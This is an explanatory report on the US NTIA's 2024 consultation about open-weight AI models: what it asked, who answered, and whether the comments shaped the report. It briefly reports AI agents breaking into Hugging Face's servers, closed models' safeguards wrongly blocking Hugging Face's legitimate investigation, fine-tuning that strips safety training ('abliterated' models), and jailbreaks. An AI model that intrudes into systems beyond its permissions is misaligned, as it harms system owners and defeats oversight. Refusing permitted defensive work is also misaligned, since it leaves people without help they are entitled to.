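# Government consultations on open-weight AI models: what they examined and how they were used

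## What are open-weight models, and why do governments consult on them?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its output for a given input. Anyone who has the weights can run, study and change the model without asking the company that built it. Meta, Google, Microsoft, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Moonshot have released open-weight models. Other companies, including Anthropic, keep their models' weights on systems they control and sell access to the models.

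Governments have found it hard to decide whether such releases should stay unrestricted, and several have asked the public, companies and experts. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the US president on telecommunications and internet policy, ran the fullest of these consultations in 2024.

### Weights, foundation models and "open source"

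To train a model, a developer feeds it a very large number of examples and adjusts its weights until the outputs meet some objective. A large model has billions of weights. Training them can be very expensive, but copying the finished file that contains them costs almost nothing, so it matters a great deal who has the file.

A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks, such as translating, writing software and summarising medical records. American policy has concentrated on a narrower class, the dual-use foundation model. A 2023 executive order defines this as a model that has at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) and performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health (Federal Register, 2023). The order gives three examples: helping non-experts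 make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses.

The size criterion is cruder than the others. In the report that followed its consultation, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA acknowledged that many capable open-weight models have fewer than 10 billion parameters and so fell outside the report's scope. It also acknowledged that better training methods let small models match older, larger ones.

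People often call open-weight models "open source", a term for software whose code anyone may read, modify and build upon. The term fits badly because a developer can publish a model's weights but withhold its training data and code. Outsiders can then alter the model but cannot rebuild it or check what data it was trained on. Alan Davidson, then the head of NTIA, put air quotes around the phrase when he opened the agency's review. In *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson on Open Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), he described more precise language as part of the "collective homework".

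### From hosted service to full download

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy, because a developer has many options in between. Its scale of release options comes from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which sets out six forms of access and sorts systems among them by how their developers first released them.

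| Form of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly, though the developer may announce the system | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged release | More over time, while the developer studies the effects | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted access | Enter prompts and see the results through a website or app | Midjourney |
| Access through an application programming interface (API) | Send requests from their own software, and sometimes adapt the model | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
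| Downloadable | Hold and change the weights, while other components may stay private | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Obtain weights, code, training data and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

In a staged release, a developer publishes a model in steps over time. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, each larger than the last, and studied possible harms in the meantime. This approach depends on keeping the weights secure until the final release. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

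A developer can also vet users at most points on the scale. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026, when it limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. According to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the episode alarmed officials in Washington. Vetting works best when the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can then revoke access. It is much weaker when users download the model. Solaiman pointed out that researchers share files within their own circles and that the developer has no reliable way of knowing. She still thought vetting was worth doing because it slows the spread.

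### What changes when a developer releases weights

NTIA identified three consequences of making weights widely available. Each brings a benefit and a risk, usually by the same mechanism.

Users can adapt the model by fine-tuning it, which is training it further on new data, such as text in a language that the original training covered poorly. They can also compress it or merge it with another model. Adapting a model takes far less skill, money and computing power than training one from scratch, and NTIA expected the difference to grow. A firm that builds an online therapy chatbot, for instance, can add filters for harmful mental-health content that a general-purpose developer might not have considered.

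Fine-tuning removes filters just as readily. A malicious user can train a model to stop refusing requests, then share the altered version. In *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, CBS News counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models, under the search term "abliterated", which describes models whose safety training someone has removed. People also "jailbreak" closed models with cunning prompts, but a company that runs its own model can screen what users send and respond to new attacks. NTIA found that these defences do not work reliably once the weights are public.

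The developer also can no longer control the model or see what people do with it. When Anthropic found customers using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned the accounts and reported them. It could do so because the models ran on a system it oversaw, whereas people can run a downloaded model without an account that the developer could ban.

But users sometimes need independence from the developer. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face then used open-weight models to help. Outside auditors have a similar need. NTIA judged that access to weights was necessary for most useful testing of foundation models, though not enough by itself for exhaustive testing.

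Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model on their own machines or on rented ones. A hospital or bank can therefore process confidential records without sending them to the developer, but the developer also cannot see when someone uses the model to write malware. Few people own the equipment needed to run the largest models. NTIA noted that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well takedown requests and other legal tools can work against them.

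A release is also irreversible. A platform can delete a file, but people who have already downloaded it can keep sharing it. Mistral published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no central party controls. A government can lift a delay later but cannot reverse a release it has allowed, so any restriction has the most effect on models that are not yet out.

That makes it hard to wait for evidence before acting. Most research on what these models can do uses models that developers have already released, and NTIA warned that proof of a danger serious enough to justify restrictions might arrive only after the dangerous model had been released. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI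 Safety Report 2026*, call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

### Four ways to gather evidence

Officials cannot rely on the industry for an answer, because AI companies disagree. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights and argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed their claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and said the opposite was at least as likely. All of these firms have a financial stake in the answer. Government specialists also see both benefits and risks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body,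 called open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI" in a post about their dangers, *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*.

The simplest way for an agency to collect views is an open request for comment, in which it publishes questions that anyone may answer. Officials hear from people they would not have known to ask, and learn about uses and harms they had not heard of. But in its 2024 notice, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA told commenters to leave out confidential and proprietary information because every comment would join the public record. That excludes much of what developers know about their unreleased models. Respondents also select themselves, and they can file claims without proving them.

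In a legislative inquiry, a committee of elected members questions witnesses, usually in public. Many committees can compel testimony or documents, so they can get answers that a company would not volunteer and put them on the record. But committees rarely have the staff or equipment to check technical answers, and they tend to choose witnesses along political lines.

A government can instead commission specialists to review what is known. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. A group like this can weigh conflicting studies and identify what remains unknown, which a collection of comments cannot do. However, it depends on existing research, and the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

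Governments can also test models themselves, which gives them measurements that written opinions cannot. UK AISI has estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. But NTIA cautioned that measuring a model's capability does not show how people will use it once it is widely available. It gave the example of deepfakes, which are a problem when a foreign agent uses one to disrupt an election, and a bigger problem when schoolchildren everywhere can make them of their classmates.

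### The mandate in Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden ordered NTIA's consultation in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. The order covered AI policy across the federal government, and section 4.6 dealt with dual-use foundation models whose weights are widely available. That section gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA and in consultation with the Secretary of State, 270 days to do two things.

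The first task was to consult companies, academics, civil society and others in public. The consultation was to cover the risks when people fine-tune these models or remove their safeguards, the benefits to innovation and research (including research on AI safety), and the voluntary, regulatory and international mechanisms that might manage both. The second task was to report to the president based on that input, with policy and regulatory recommendations. The deadline was in late July 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

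Biden could have set a rule, as he did elsewhere in the same order. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies developing potential dual-use foundation models to report on their training plans, how they protect their weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Until officials settled on better criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

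The closest Section 4.6 comes to explaining the gentler treatment of open weights is its opening sentence, which refers to "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks". In 2023 the government had no agreed way of weighing one against the other. Davidson told Axios, in *Biden team wades into open source AI controversy* (2023), "I'm glad no one jumped to one conclusion or the other," adding that "that would be easy to do."

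A rule on release would also have been much less targeted than a duty to report. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani argued in *What the executive order means for openness in AI* that serious enough liability for misuse would amount to a ban on releasing weights, because developers cannot control what others do with them after release. A requirement to prevent particular uses would be impossible to meet for the same reason. They also noted that every open model up to then fell well below the 10²⁶ threshold, which suggests that spending nine months on study was less risky than it would have been if open models had been at the frontier.

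The law was also uncertain. NTIA later noted that restrictions might require new legal authority, and some commenters told the agency that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers publishing weights, much as some courts have held that it covers open-source software. Opponents would probably have challenged an immediate restriction in court before the government had gathered the evidence to defend it. The restriction also would not have bound developers abroad, and the risks would have remained if those developers released comparable models.

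## What did the 2024 American consultation ask, and how was it run?

NTIA had 270 days from 30 October 2023 to consult the public and report to the president. It gathered written views through a request for comment, and people had 35 days to reply.

### The timetable

NTIA (2023) opened the review on 13 December 2023 at an event hosted by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington nonprofit that works on digital rights. Davidson asked the audience which questions the agency should try to answer, and the agency said a formal request for comment would follow early in 2024. It published its questions ten weeks after the event.

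NTIA (2024) released the request on 21 February, 114 days into the period. The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published it on 26 February. The public then had 30 days to comment, until 27 March.

The second public event, held on 21 March at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, focused on national security. Davidson (2024), in *National Security and Open Weight Models*, asked how foreign adversaries might use open-weight models and how the models might serve American interests. In the panel discussion (CSIS, *Surveying the Future of U.S. Open Foundation Model Policy*, 2024), Travis Hall, the NTIA official in charge of the work, said that NTIA would write the report and other agencies would review it. The president and agencies with rulemaking power would then decide whether to act on it.

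On 5 April, NTIA (2024) announced that it had received 332 written comments and that they were available in the docket, the public file for the request.

NTIA appears to have met the order's deadline, which was for giving the report to the president, not for publishing it. The deadline was 26 July, 270 days from 30 October, although Hall told the CSIS audience that he believed it was 27 July. On 26 July, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) said that agencies had finished every 270-day task on schedule, and described this report as prepared and soon to be released. NTIA (2024) published the report on 30 July, and Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) also put its delivery in the week before publication.

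### The questions

The request contains nine numbered questions and 43 sub-questions. Commenters could answer as many as they liked and raise other matters. NTIA asked them to give the number of each question they answered, which makes replies to the same question easier to compare.

| Group | Sub-questions | One thing NTIA asked | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Defining "open" and "widely available" | 5 | Are weights widely available once 10,000 organisations have them, or a million, or only on open publication? | Download counts and the history of leaked weights |
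| 2. Risks | 8 | How do the security risks compare with those of closed models and other software? | Experiments that give similar people an open-weight model, a closed one or only a search engine |
| 3. Benefits | 5 | How can open weights make AI safer and more secure? | Safety research that needed access to weights |
| 4. Other components | 0 | Does it change the risks or benefits if other parts of the model are public too? | Audits of, and attacks on, models released with and without their training data |
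| 5. Safeguards and evaluations | 7 | Can anyone regain control of public weights, at what cost and how reliably? | Takedown records and technical trials |
| 6. Law and business, including lessons from open-source software | 4 | Which licences are most common, and what are their trade-offs? | Licence data from hosting platforms and records of enforcement |
| 7. The role of government and others | 11 | Should platforms host models that fail safety standards, and who should set the standards? | Platforms' moderation records and experience with other hosted content |
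| 8. Planning for change | 3 | Will the amount of computing used in training remain a useful threshold? | Training and test data for many models |
| 9. Anything else | 0 | Which other issues or related technologies matter? | Whatever commenters thought NTIA had missed |

Some items contain several questions. One sub-question in the first group covers how long an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, how that delay will change, which variables drive it and how those will change. Researchers can measure past delays by recording when closed and open-weight models first reached the same score on the same test. Future delays depend partly on whether a few companies keep releasing their best weights, and those companies may not disclose their plans. The delay matters because it is the time a government has to prepare after a dangerous capability appears in a closed model.

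The comparison in the second group requires more than a list of dangers. Showing that an open-weight model can help write malware does not show that releasing the weights made anything worse, because a closed chatbot or a search engine might give the same help. At the March event, Hall asked commenters to establish this baseline of existing help and to propose specific policies for specific risks. For harms not yet seen, Hall wanted them to name capabilities that officials could watch for and remedies that would not destroy innovation. Aviya Skowron, head of policy at EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory that releases open-weight models, wanted to discuss risks one at a time, because each has its own baseline and remedies.

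NTIA asked about some subjects as both risks and benefits. For example, it asked whether open-weight models could reduce or advance equity in services such as healthcare and criminal justice. It is harder to judge whether the consultation emphasized risks or benefits overall, because the background section gave three paragraphs to benefits and one to risks, but NTIA then asked more sub-questions about risks.

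NTIA asked whether a cutoff such as the executive order's 10²⁶ training operations would help to manage risk in the long term, particularly the risk from open weights. Commenters in March 2024 had no known model above that cutoff to study. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the first model in its dataset estimated to exceed the cutoff was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

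*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models training-compute thresholds would capture through 2028. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Such counts help a regulator estimate its workload, but they do not show whether the threshold catches the most dangerous models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. A threshold at that level would miss most of a leading developer's new models, which gives reason to doubt that it would catch the most dangerous ones.

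Measurement could not settle some of the other questions. NTIA asked how to balance innovation, competition and security, and whether any people or organisations should not have access to open-weight models. Evidence can show how much a restriction would hinder research and how many attacks it might prevent, but officials still have to decide how much harm to research they would accept to prevent those attacks. Hall expected the review to need "some normative assessments", meaning judgements about values. Hall also found it unusual that technical experts disagreed even about what current models could do.

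### Costs and benefits of the design

Respondents had thirty days to comment on questions ranging from licensing law to national defence. That was enough time for an organisation to write down what it already knew, but rarely enough to run a new experiment. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in the San Francisco Bay Area, had already studied six kinds of risk across seven levels of access to AI models, and found that one of the six fell as access widened. It had since begun a second study, on ways to reduce the other five. Steve Kelly, the institute's chief trust officer, told the CSIS audience that this study would miss the comment deadline, but he hoped it would appear in time to inform the government's work.

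A short comment period also favours organisations that already follow policy in Washington. Skowron said that open-source developers generally have no policy teams and pay little attention to Washington. The long list of questions may have made matters worse. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor of international affairs at George Washington University, studied the replies in *Talking to a Brick Wall* (2025) and found that most respondents concentrated on one or two questions.

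The president's deadline explains much of the haste. After comments closed, NTIA had 121 days to read them, write the report and take it through review by other agencies. A 60-day comment period would have left only 91. NTIA could have asked its questions sooner, but it used part of the first 114 days after the president's order to work out what to ask. Hall said the agency had been talking to people since the order and was still willing to meet with those who wanted to speak to it outside the written process.

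NTIA also gave commenters no draft policy to react to. By contrast, the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's model-testing body, published technical guidelines that summer on preventing the misuse of dual-use foundation models and invited comments on them. A company can respond to such guidelines by saying which step it could not carry out or what a step would cost, but it is easier to answer in generalities when an agency asks only what role the government should play. NTIA went straight from the comments to a final report, so people outside government could not correct its recommendations before the president received them.

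The argument for starting without a draft is that writing one would have required NTIA to take a position before hearing the evidence, and many commenters would have spent their time attacking or defending that position. Hall said the agency had no "predetermined outcome". It also had no power to turn a draft into a rule. It needed workable options more than reactions to a single proposal, and Hall asked commenters to suggest such options.

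The ban on confidential material limited answers to the questions about safeguards and evaluations the most. A developer's unpublished tests might show how quickly fine-tuning removes a safeguard, or how much a model helps someone build a biological weapon, but the developer could submit those results only by making them public. Some results would be dangerous to publish, because a detailed account of how a safeguard fails is useful to attackers.

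The government could also obtain such results through the executive order's separate requirement that companies report their red-team tests. But no model in Epoch AI's dataset passed that requirement's general threshold until 2025, and the order, as printed in the Federal Register, did not link those reports to the consultation. The reports therefore probably did little to supply the results missing from the docket.

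Keeping comments public is still useful because critics and competitors can check the claims in them, and small developers can see what large ones are telling the government. If NTIA had accepted secret test results, outsiders would have had to trust the agency's interpretation of the companies' data.

NTIA had less choice about scope, because the executive order had already defined the models it was to study. Hall said that there were "not many" of them at the time, so commenters had few real cases and had to extrapolate from weaker models. The order's size criterion, tens of billions of parameters, is also poorly suited to some of the harms that NTIA listed in the request. For example, image generators with far fewer parameters can produce fake intimate images of people without their consent.

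The narrow scope kept attention on the models most relevant to national security, and a parameter count is easier to check than a claim that a model is dangerous. NTIA also softened the restriction by inviting discussion of models outside the definition and asking whether it should consider them when choosing measures of risk.

Skowron objected to a different boundary, the focus on weights, arguing that many harms arise when someone deploys a model or spreads its output, so the best remedy is often something other than restricting the weights. For example, a person who uses a model to design a pathogen still needs someone to make the DNA, and Skowron thought it more practical to control the companies that sell DNA than to stop a model from producing a particular sequence. Commenters could make this argument in reply to the broad questions about government's role or under "anything else".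 Hall said this was the kind of proposal NTIA needed to hear, but warned that some alternatives, such as moderating online content, are very hard to carry out.

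## Who answered, and did their comments shape the report?

Most of the replies to NTIA's request came from individuals, and most commenters favoured open-weight models. NTIA cited dozens of comments in its report, so Aaronson, who studied the replies and how NTIA handled them, goes too far in concluding that the agency did not respond to them. But NTIA rarely explained why it accepted one argument and set aside another, so it is hard to tell how much the comments changed its conclusions.

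### Who the commenters were

Aaronson's team listed every respondent and grouped them by how they described themselves in the comment or on a website. The team then asked how and when officials engaged the public, what background material they provided, whether they tried to reach a broad cross-section of people, who took part, and whether there was evidence that officials used the replies. Aaronson rated the result on a scale that specialists in public participation use, which rises from informing the public to consulting, involving, collaborating with and finally empowering it. She judged that NTIA had informed and consulted its usual constituents but had done little more.

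| Type of respondent | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 | 74% |
| Firms | 30 | 9% |
| Think tanks, university groups and research institutions | 25 | 8% |
| Non-profits and charities | 17 | 5% |
| Business or trade associations | 9 | 3% |
| Other | 4 | 1% |
| Total | 326 | 100% |

NTIA counted 332 comments, six more than Aaronson. She removed duplicates before counting, which probably explains the difference, although neither she nor NTIA reconciles the two figures. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that promotes open-source software and filed its own comment, gives a third total of 362 in its round-up, *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*. That figure may be a misprint.

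Every comment counts equally in these totals. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and two other organisations filed one joint comment. The Center for Democracy & Technology sent at least 40 pages, while several individuals sent vague remarks, tweets or artwork. Databricks, a data-processing company, was one of the few respondents to answer every question.

Of the 241 individuals, 81 did not give their full names. That is 34% of the individuals and a quarter of all respondents, which Aaronson considered extremely high. Some gave initials or a first name, or mentioned a job, such as artist, systems engineer or high school teacher. Many of them strongly supported open-source systems. People may have good reasons to withhold their names, such as disagreeing with an employer, but readers then cannot tell what stake they have in the answer. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which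 audits federal agencies for Congress, also warned that agencies did not clearly explain how they posted commenters' identities, so readers could misjudge who had sent a comment or how many people had commented.

Most respondents who gave their names had a direct stake in the outcome, and very few wrote as consumers. Aaronson regards this as typical of democracies and cites the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that people spend their limited time on the few issues they care about most. A company that builds its product on open weights has a much stronger reason to write to NTIA than someone who might one day be the victim of a deepfake and may never hear of the request.

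Aaronson found little sign that NTIA had publicised the request beyond the official notice and its two public events. She accepted that it might have done more out of public view, as Hall's remarks at CSIS suggest. Her assessment of the background material is inconsistent. In her findings, she thought it too unclear, or too uninteresting to the wider public, to produce well-informed comments, but in her conclusion she wrote that NTIA had given participants the information they needed.

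### The arguments in the docket

Researchers from Stanford and Princeton, including Rishi Bommasani, urged NTIA to judge open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to that of closed models and existing tools such as search engines. A restriction that prevents no added risk would still burden researchers and small firms. The group expected open weights to increase competition among companies that build products on the models, but not among suppliers of computing power and specialised hardware.

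Commenters who accepted this test reached different conclusions. Databricks wrote that the benefits substantially outweighed the marginal risks, so developers should be free to release weights "even at the frontier level". The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also thought marginal risk was important, but it knew of no published evaluation of how much biological design tools would help someone develop a weapon. When nobody has measured a risk, commenters can treat the lack of evidence as a reason either to allow releases or to prepare for harm.

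Supporters of openness were most concerned about the people who would lose access. Databricks told NTIA that the biggest risks it saw came from prohibition, which would harm productivity, science, competition and transparency. According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, EleutherAI argued that open weights protect privacy and give more control to people who know the setting in which a model will run.

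The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, said that a rule replacing downloads with hosted access might stop academic laboratories from sharing their biological design tools at all. These laboratories build most such tools, and many lack the time, money and equipment to run a hosted service. This objection is stronger than a general appeal to innovation because it identifies who could not comply and why.

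The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) told NTIA to be wary when AI companies that want protection from competitors make sweeping claims about danger. It also warned that if many services rely on a few closed models, one compromised model could cause widespread failures. a16z has a financial interest too, since it invests in start-ups, which save money when they can build on free models.

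Civil society groups raised concerns beyond the companies' case. The ACLU and its co-signatories warned that a large developer might promote openness while benefiting from outsiders' work, then abandon it once smaller rivals can no longer compete. They also pointed out that cloud companies have no obligation to host open models. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supported openness but did not think it was enough to create a competitive market. Thorn, a nonprofit that works to protect children from sexual abuse, said offenders were already using open models to turn ordinary pictures of children into sexual images for extortion.

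OpenAI said it supported both open and closed releases and had published the weights of some of its own models, including the speech-recognition model Whisper. Aaronson quotes the company as saying that keeping weights private had let it study and reduce risks it discovered only after release. OpenAI gave NTIA the example of state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyber operations. OpenAI and Microsoft detected and disrupted them, which OpenAI said would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion because it sells access to closed models, but a developer can detect and disrupt misuse more easily when it hosts the model. The example does not show how much the disruption achieved, because the hackers could have moved to another model.

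Some commenters wanted conditions on release. Anthony Barrett, who wrote as an individual, proposed a staged release in which developers would publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerged over a sufficient period of restricted access and they had enough confidence in their control of the risks. The best argument for this is that publication is irreversible. But a trial could miss dangers that arise only when outsiders can alter the weights, and the proposal does not specify how long a sufficient period would be. Barrett also thought protected access for independent researchers could provide many of the safety benefits that people attribute to open weights.

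Johns Hopkins cited Evo, a model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins, as an example of the danger of altering a released model. Within a month of Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. Johns Hopkins concluded that a developer who leaves a dangerous ability out of a model cannot ensure that it stays out once the weights are public. It did not ask for immediate export controls on dual-use foundation models, but it wanted the government to prepare them so that officials could act quickly if needed.

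Other proposals would tie access more closely to risk. The Transformative Futures Institute favoured access through an API, which lets a developer block misuse and keep testing the model. RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government, thought such arrangements could preserve many of the benefits of open weights and remove some of the risks, though it also said open weights help outsiders find flaws and biases. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, asked the government to set risk thresholds, including a category of unacceptable risk, and to link the required precautions to test results. It also worried that overly strict rules would concentrate the market.

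None of these proposals features prominently in the Open Source Initiative's round-up. Its 31 summaries include the Future Society but not Barrett, RAND, Johns Hopkins or OpenAI. The round-up is useful for understanding the case for openness, but it isn't a balanced sample of the comments on the docket.

### What the docket says about public opinion

The support for openness in the docket contrasts with a 2023 poll that Aaronson cites. In an online survey for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, YouGov asked 1,128 people whether "we" should open-source powerful AI models. Of these, 23% said yes, 47% said no and 30% did not know.

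The wording probably encouraged opposition. The question first said that anyone can use and alter an open-source model. It then described the supporters' case in general terms, saying that open models spread power and benefits widely instead of concentrating them in a few entities. The opponents' case came next and included the risk that bad actors would build biological weapons and spread propaganda. The question did not mention privacy, independent testing or whether closed models would give attackers the same help. It also described open-source models as ones whose code is public, without mentioning weights.

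Despite those flaws, opponents outnumbered supporters two to one in the poll, and there is no reason to think the docket represents the public better. Its respondents chose to write in, and many work in the field. Aaronson reports that most of them supported open-source systems, but her tables group them by type, not position, so there is no percentage to compare with the poll's. NTIA could learn from the docket which arguments informed and interested people make, but not how many Americans agree with them. The poll suggests that many Americans had no settled view.

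### Did NTIA use the comments?

Aaronson wrote that NTIA gave no details of the public response in its final report and barely referred to the comments. The only sign she found that the agency had considered them was Davidson's speech at CSIS in March 2024. She also tried to interview staff, but NTIA's listed contact stopped replying to her emails, and the agency cancelled an October discussion that Davidson had helped to arrange. She compared the experience to talking to a brick wall, which gave the study its title. The cancelled meeting reflects badly on NTIA's openness to researchers, but it doesn't show how officials used the comments while writing the report.

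NTIA wrote in its report that its findings rest "in large part" on feedback, which included written comments, public events and other outreach. The report cited comments in at least 70 endnotes, drawing on more than 50 submissions and often quoting them with page numbers. It also used a response that the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sent in May, after the deadline.

The main text helps explain Aaronson's criticism, because NTIA seldom mentioned commenters there and almost never named them. It published no breakdown of who had written, no count of their positions and no list of the proposals it had accepted or rejected. It also drew far more on organisations than on individuals, citing roughly half of the 85 respondents that Aaronson did not classify as individuals but only a handful of the 241 individuals. The people it quoted in its analysis of risks and benefits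 had all given their names, so anonymous commenters would have found little there to suggest that anyone had read their replies.

A citation shows that NTIA found a comment useful for some purpose, but to answer the comment, the agency would have had to say whether it agreed and why. US agencies must respond to significant comments when they make a regulation, but NTIA was writing advice and had no such duty. It came closest to a direct answer with OpenAI, whose account of the state-linked hackers it described in the main text. NTIA replied that the hackers had used closed models, which suggested that adversaries might do so even when open ones were available. This is fair, but it misses OpenAI's main point, that it could stop the hackers because the models were closed.

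On other matters NTIA reported disagreement without resolving it. It had asked how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. The company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year, while the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated about 18 months. Stability AI said the delay had fallen from about 28 months to between eight and ten. Meta said no general estimate was possible, and EleutherAI said the delay was hard to predict reliably because it depended mainly on funding. NTIA put all these answers in one endnote and wrote in the main text that similar abilities were likely to reach open models "within months or years". It did not assess which estimate was best, but later recommended that the government measure the delay.

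NTIA treated the First Amendment the same way. It gave the commenters' free-speech argument one sentence in the main text. In the endnote, it cited several submissions, including eight pages from the Center for Democracy & Technology, along with an article that argued the opposite. It did not say which side it found more convincing. That was defensible in a report that recommended no immediate restriction, but it left the president without NTIA's view on whether a future restriction would survive in court.

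Barrett's proposal received less attention than it deserved. NTIA cited it as an example of a policy the government could make compulsory, then discussed the disadvantages of restrictions in general. It acknowledged that the disadvantages might be smaller for targeted restrictions than for broad ones. But it did not explain why the evidence was too weak even for a temporary delay, which would interfere with research much less than a ban.

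It is even harder to tell whether comments changed NTIA's views. The clearest possible example is the marginal-risk approach, which NTIA used throughout and said commenters generally accepted, quoting 17 submissions in support. But six days before the comment period ended, Davidson had already said at CSIS that the agency had learned marginal risk was important. Early comments or private meetings may have persuaded officials, or officials may have favoured the approach from the start and welcomed the support. Without a draft, outsiders cannot compare NTIA's views before and after it read the comments.

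The evidence that comments shaped particular passages is stronger. NTIA cited two comments when it warned that open weights might create only an appearance of competition. The ACLU's was about the power of cloud companies, and Mozilla's was about large firms that benefit from shared work without reinvesting in the people who produced it. These arguments complicated the simple case that many companies had made for openness. NTIA also chose to discuss biological design tools of any size, even though most were too small to meet the executive order's size criterion, and it quoted Johns Hopkins on Evo in the same passage.

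NTIA's central recommendation also resembles what Johns Hopkins had asked for in its comment. Both organizations opposed immediate restrictions but wanted the government to be ready to impose them. NTIA cited that part of the comment only to illustrate uncertainty about future models, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. The evidence supports a narrower criticism than Aaronson's. NTIA read and used many comments, but it gave commenters no way to see what difference their comments had made.

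### Other ways to ask the public

Aaronson recommends that the government combine several methods, including citizen science, in which members of the public help with research. She argues that participants feel valued and can produce richer and more varied data than officials would collect alone. She acknowledges that the data may be inaccurate, incomplete or unrepresentative, and that many people may think the work too demanding or suitable only for trained scientists. Citizen science would also suit some of NTIA's questions better than others. Volunteers could record deepfakes, for instance, but could not safely test whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

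Her examples from Taiwan and New Zealand are closer to organised public discussion than to scientific fieldwork. She also describes citizens' assemblies, in which organisers invite a random sample of people, let them question experts and then ask for their views. In 2023 Baobao Zhang, a professor at Syracuse University, held a national online assembly on AI in the United States and paid 40 people to take part. The social media company Meta and Stanford University ran a larger exercise on bullying and harassment, with nearly 6,000 people from 32 countries. They considered 56 proposals over a weekend, and a similar group answered the same questionnaires without the discussions, so the organisers could see what deliberation had changed.

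An assembly would have suited the value judgements that NTIA could not settle with measurements. It would also have reached people who never read the Federal Register. But it costs more than a request for comment, takes time to organise, and may not produce agreement. At a 2023 conference that Aaronson organised, participants used AI software to look for common ground on governing the data behind generative AI and found little.

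A randomly selected assembly would also have the problem with the YouGov question, because most participants would know little about open weights beforehand and their conclusions would depend heavily on the briefing papers and the experts. Meta and Stanford tried to reduce this influence by setting out arguments for and against each proposal and having experts with competing views answer questions. An American agency would have to do the same on a subject on which specialists disagree.

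## How do reviewers separate the risk of open weights from the risk of AI in general?

Reviewers separate the risk of open weights from the risk of AI in general by looking for marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing weights adds beyond a baseline. The baseline can be the risk posed by closed models, other technologies or already released models.

NTIA separated the two risks because a rule about open weights can only prevent harms that depend on the weights being open. It also wanted to avoid holding open models to stricter rules than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

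### Where the method came from

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues) set out the method on 27 February 2024, a day after NTIA's questions appeared in the Federal Register. Most of its 25 authors were academics, but some worked for Meta, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the Open Source Initiative, all of which publish, host or promote open models.

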